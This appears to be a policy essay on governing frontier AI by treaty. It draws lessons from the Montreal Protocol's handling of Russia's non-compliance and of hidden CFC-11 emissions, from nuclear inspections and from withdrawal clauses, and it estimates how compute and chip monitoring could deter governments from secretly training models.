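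Macron has proposed using access to customers, rather than access to chips, as leverage. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets, allAfrica reports. This would pressure companies directly, including American ones whose government won't sign. Google and Meta could hardly abandon the combined market of the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada.

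The plan would need much firmer commitments than the Paris Call contains. It would also face the difficulty that made the ozone parties give up on restricting imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers how its developer secured the model during training, so regulators would have to demand documents and send auditors. Models that anyone can download are even harder to keep out, and The Indian Express points out that Chinese models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The American government might also retaliate. In 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

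### When the largest producers are outside

The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Community all ratified the Montreal Protocol before it entered into force. Its members therefore accounted for most of the world market when the trade ban began, and the ban was never needed to bring in a leading producer. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) describes how the shrinking market for countries outside the treaty then produced a tipping point. An AI treaty with a similar ban but without the United States and China would begin with the smaller part of the market, and its members would be giving up the best products, which only those two countries make.

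That makes the threat hard to believe. A party to the ozone treaty that stopped importing CFCs from outsiders could still buy them, or substitutes, from other parties. But a country that banned both American and Chinese models would put its own companies at a disadvantage, and they would soon ask for exceptions. The suppliers of chips and chip-making machines could seriously harm American developers by refusing to sell to them, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence and are very unlikely to try.

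If the United States joined and China did not, the parties would have much more to withhold from China. But American export controls already deny China many of the best chips, so the remaining leverage lies mostly in offering to sell them again. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025. It processes most of the world's supply, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. Sanctions could therefore be expensive for both countries.

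A trade ban is a poor way to bring the United States and China into an AI treaty as its first two parties. Each would have to join because it thought the treaty was worthwhile. Once both had joined, and the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea had followed, a ban on selling advanced chips to non-parties would give other countries a strong reason to join, because almost none of them could train a frontier model without those chips.

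## Monitoring, enforcement and withdrawal

If the United States and China both joined an AI treaty, each would worry that the other might secretly break it or leave after getting ahead. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have dealt with both open failure and hidden cheating. In the 1990s, Russia admitted that it couldn't meet its limits, and other countries paid to close its factories. Two decades later, scientists measuring the air discovered that someone in eastern China was making or using banned CFCs without reporting it.

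### How the ozone parties handle violations

Each party to the Montreal Protocol must report every year how much of each controlled chemical it made, imported and exported. The secretariat compares the figures with the treaty's limits, but it has no inspectors to verify them. In the early years many governments reported late. By the end of October 1998, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, only 88 of the 168 parties that owed data for 1997 had sent it.

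The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the procedure for violations. Another party can submit evidence against a country, the secretariat can follow up a problem in the reports, or a country can report itself if it has tried in good faith and failed to comply. The case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties from different regions that normally meets twice a year. The committee looks for "an amicable solution" and can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It then makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which makes the decision.

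Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, the parties can respond to a violation by helping the country with money, technology or data collection, issuing a formal caution, or suspending some of its rights under the treaty. A violation carries little disgrace, since the parties have adopted decisions on violations by France and the European Union as well as by much poorer countries. Some of the Implementation Committee's work is bookkeeping. In 2025, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, it told Armenia that the committee needed more evidence before it could revise the country's HFC baseline.

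### Russia, 1995 to 2002

Russia made about 10 per cent of the world's ozone-depleting substances in 1992 and used about 7 per cent, according to the Global Environment Facility's Independent Evaluation Office. Russia counted as a rich country under the Montreal Protocol, so it had to give up CFCs by the start of 1996, while its economy was collapsing.

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might not meet their obligations, and the other parties treated the warning as a self-report. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, the parties recommended international aid for Russia, but said payments should depend on settling any questions about its reports with the committee. A year later, in *Decision VIII/25*, they found Russia in violation and kept the condition on aid.

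Russia's consumption of CFCs fell from 20,990 weighted tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, and it promised to finish phasing them out by June 2000. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, from 1998, the parties agreed to treat Russia like a country in good standing as long as it kept to its schedule. They warned that if it didn't, they might use trade restrictions to stop its supply of CFCs.

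Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which serves only developing countries. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to close its CFC factories, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility (edie, *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*). Russia then missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but the parties did not carry out their threat. Russia stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000. The companies received their money only after monitors had confirmed the closures, and the World Bank was to keep checking the sites for five years (edie, *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). In 2002 the parties noted that Russia's data for 2001 showed a complete phase-out (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIV/35*).

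Aid caused less of the fall in production than this sequence suggests. According to a World Bank project document, Russian output of ozone-depleting substances fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, so about 90 per cent of it had gone before donors paid to close any plant. The economic collapse probably caused most of that decline. The money removed the risk that production would recover along with the economy. The seven enterprises could have made about 140,000 tonnes a year, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Donors paid a final price of $26.2 million, according to India Environment Portal's *West pays Russia to close ozone destroying plants* (2000), which is less than $200 for each tonne of yearly capacity.

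Helping violators makes sense when a government wants to comply but can't afford to. A government that broke an AI treaty would more likely do so to get a better system than its rival's. Such a government would have no reason to report itself, and an offer of technical assistance wouldn't change its mind.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly to make insulating foam, and the worldwide ban on producing it took full effect in 2010. Scientists can estimate how much still escapes by watching how quickly the amount in the air declines. If B is the total in the atmosphere, ΔB its change over a year and τ the average lifetime of a molecule, yearly emissions are

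E = ΔB + B/τ

With round numbers, if the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of a gas and a molecule lasts 55 years on average, the atmosphere destroys 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, factories and old equipment must have released the other 55,000.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measures CFC-11 at 12 remote sites. After 2012, concentrations fell half as fast as before, according to Domain-b's *Banned by Montreal Protocol, rising ozone-destroying chemical found polluting oceans*. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year (25 ± 13 per cent). Governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

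The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 could have slowed without new production. The stratosphere might have been destroying less of the gas, but simulations suggested that this could account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions. Old foam and refrigerators might also have been leaking faster. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, a later analysis of these old stocks, found that they could not explain the rise after 2012 either. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

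*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to its source. It combined measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma with computer models that used weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any station to be detected.

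The measurements couldn't show which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had visited Chinese foam makers in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11. The Sentinel, an Indian newspaper, reported that laboratory tests later confirmed this use at three companies.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants (The Conversation, 2019). The treaty's parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to investigate, and it delivered its final report in September 2019 (TEAP, 2019). Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 average. The parties didn't suspend any of China's rights. Exposure was probably enough because the government had little to gain from protecting foam makers who wanted a cheaper gas. But the new foam still contains CFC-11, and estimates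 of how much it added to existing stocks range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Much of that will leak out over the coming decades.

The national reports would never have revealed these emissions. Scientists found them because the wind carried them out of China to places where they could be measured without anyone's permission. NOAA and the research networks that ran the Asian stations operated independently of the treaty, and their records went back far enough to show that emissions had changed.

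Even so, six years passed between the start of the rise and the study that located it. Monitoring also has large gaps. Emissions of HCFC-141b, another foam-making chemical, rose between 2017 and 2021, but *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* could not locate the source. The regions that scientists could observe well produced only about 30 per cent of the world total. The environmental group NRDC reports that several regions have no monitoring stations and that the parties have set aside $400,000 to evaluate possible sites.

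### Why the Stockholm Convention waited 19 years

Article 17 of the Stockholm Convention required the parties to approve a compliance procedure "as soon as practicable". The convention took effect in May 2004, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2023 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2023) still listed the procedure among the tasks facing that year's meeting.

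Money was the main obstacle to creating a compliance committee for the Stockholm Convention. Under the convention, how far developing countries carry out their duties depends on how far rich countries pay, so developing countries didn't want a committee to judge them without also judging the donors. Governments also disagreed about who should be able to start a case, and because they sought consensus, a few opponents could delay the decision from one meeting to the next. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had an easier task because they created their dedicated fund at about the same time as their committee, and committee members could compare a country's yearly tonnage of ozone-depleting substances with a fixed limit.

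In May 2023 the parties finally adopted a procedure meant to help countries comply. A committee can look into a country's difficulties, advise it and recommend support, but can't impose penalties. This could reduce late reporting and strengthen weak national laws, but it won't do much to find PCB-filled transformers that a government has never counted.

### What other countries could see of AI

Training an AI model takes chips and electricity, though it releases no distinctive gas. An Nvidia H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, 90-day training runs would need the following.

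| Training run | H100 chips | Power | Roughly as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 37,000 American homes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 3,700 homes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 370 homes |

Satellites can photograph the substation and cooling equipment that a 45-megawatt site needs, but a site that draws 0.45 megawatts could be an ordinary office building. So monitors enforcing the two draft bans with limits of 10²⁴ FLOP couldn't rely on satellites and power records and would have to know where the chips were. That explains why one of the drafts requires registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

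Chips are easier to track when they are new, because so few factories make the best ones. Manufacturers could report each sale, and inspectors could check serial numbers. A nearby server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

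Losing track of even a small share of chips would matter. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and monitors lost track of 1 per cent of them, a government that gathered those 100,000 chips in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Monitors would also lack records for the many chips that companies sold before record-keeping began.

Inspectors inside a data centre could not tell by looking whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, so they would need another way to check. They could require a developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training, then rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training to check that the declared data and code turn one copy into the next. That would expose some false declarations but give foreign inspectors access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. *Treaty-Following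 AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this conflict a "security-transparency tradeoff".

The article proposes building AI agents that refuse orders that would break a treaty. If this worked, governments would need to monitor each other's use of agents less closely. But they would still want proof that their rivals were running agents that refuse such orders, and the proposal wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

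Some violations would leave almost nothing to inspect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies it can run it without training anything. Better training methods are even harder to detect, because a researcher can simply remember them. They also make chip monitoring less useful over time, because they reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability.

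### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports much criticism of this model. Critics point out that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead the field, and that AI may change faster than an agency can adapt. Governments also agree much less about the danger than they did after Hiroshima.

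Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz describes, is more optimistic. He argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than some nuclear tasks governments have managed, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Preparation matters because governments that wait for a crisis before negotiating will not have tested equipment ready to install.

Nuclear inspectors have often depended on other people to tell them where to look. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had continued under a treaty with no inspections. For AI, such tips would come from company employees and foreign intelligence services. A hidden project would need engineers, electricians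 and chip suppliers, any of whom might talk, so protecting whistleblowers could be one of the cheapest parts of verification.

The IAEA can't punish anyone. It reports to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. For a treaty between those two countries, the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow are a better model because each side inspected the other. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors stayed around the clock at certain facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Inspectors could do something similar at a chip factory or a large data centre, although chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

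Those inspections lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty has since expired. An AI treaty would face the same risk of losing its inspections in any crisis over Taiwan.

### Leaving a treaty

A country can also openly stop complying by withdrawing. Both chemical treaties let a party leave on one year's notice after an initial period, though no party has left the Montreal Protocol. Under Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, but many governments would refuse to join a treaty they couldn't leave.

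| Agreement | When a party may give notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | After four years | One year |
| Stockholm Convention | After three years | One year |
| Paris Agreement | After three years | One year |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | If extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Six months |
| New START | If extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Three months |
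| Finke's proposal for AI | In extraordinary circumstances | Four months |

The last row comes from Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how a cap on training compute should end. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse. Finke borrows the Vienna Convention on ozone's approach of leaving the hard details until later, but this plan begins with a limit and postpones only the decision on when to lift it.

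Finke bases the four-month withdrawal period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the parties would need to be free of the treaty by the time the outsider finished. Without such a country, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

A four-month notice period would protect a party better against outsiders than against another party. A government could spend those months buying chips and preparing data, then start training the day the period ended. Its rivals would expect this and do the same, so a notice of withdrawal might restart the race at once. A longer notice period would give diplomats more time, but it would tempt a government that felt threatened to cheat rather than wait.

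Past withdrawals from treaties would give each side reasons to doubt the other. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

### How much a short lead changes

If a country cheated on CFCs for a few years, others could still limit the damage by stopping it later. Some people expect AI to be different, because a slightly better system could speed up the research that produces the next one, or give its owner a military advantage that nobody could reverse. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If a lead of that size matters, a monitoring system as slow as the one that caught the CFC-11 emissions would be useless.

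Suppose a government needs n months of secret work to gain a decisive lead, and monitors have the same chance p of detecting the work each month. The government then finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Months of secret work | If monitors have a 20% chance each month | If they have a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 22% |
| 7 | 21% | 3% |
| 12 | 7% | 0.2% |

If cheating takes seven months and the chance of detection is 20 per cent each month, cheating is worthwhile only if success is worth about four times the loss from getting caught. At 40 per cent, success must be worth about 35 times that loss. Even imperfect monitoring can therefore deter cheating, and arms control negotiators have long accepted it if it would reveal significant violations in time to respond.

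This is the best reply to people who say that AI can't be verified because nobody can see algorithms or copied files. Monitors don't need to see everything if the largest training runs remain visible and smaller ones give only a small advantage. The reply becomes weaker as training gets more efficient, since more dangerous systems would then fit in smaller buildings. The example also depends on each month bringing a fresh chance of discovery, but a well-hidden site may be as hard to find in the seventh month as in the first.

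Deterrence also depends on the response to a discovered violation. If a government believed that winning would let it dominate its rivals permanently, the threat of sanctions might not stop it. Finke describes proposals for a stronger response, in which the parties would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any party could halt development by withholding its key. That would remove the delay between detection and response, but no such system exists, and each government would have to let the others switch off its data centres. Finke expects that without such a system, the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a country's reputation.
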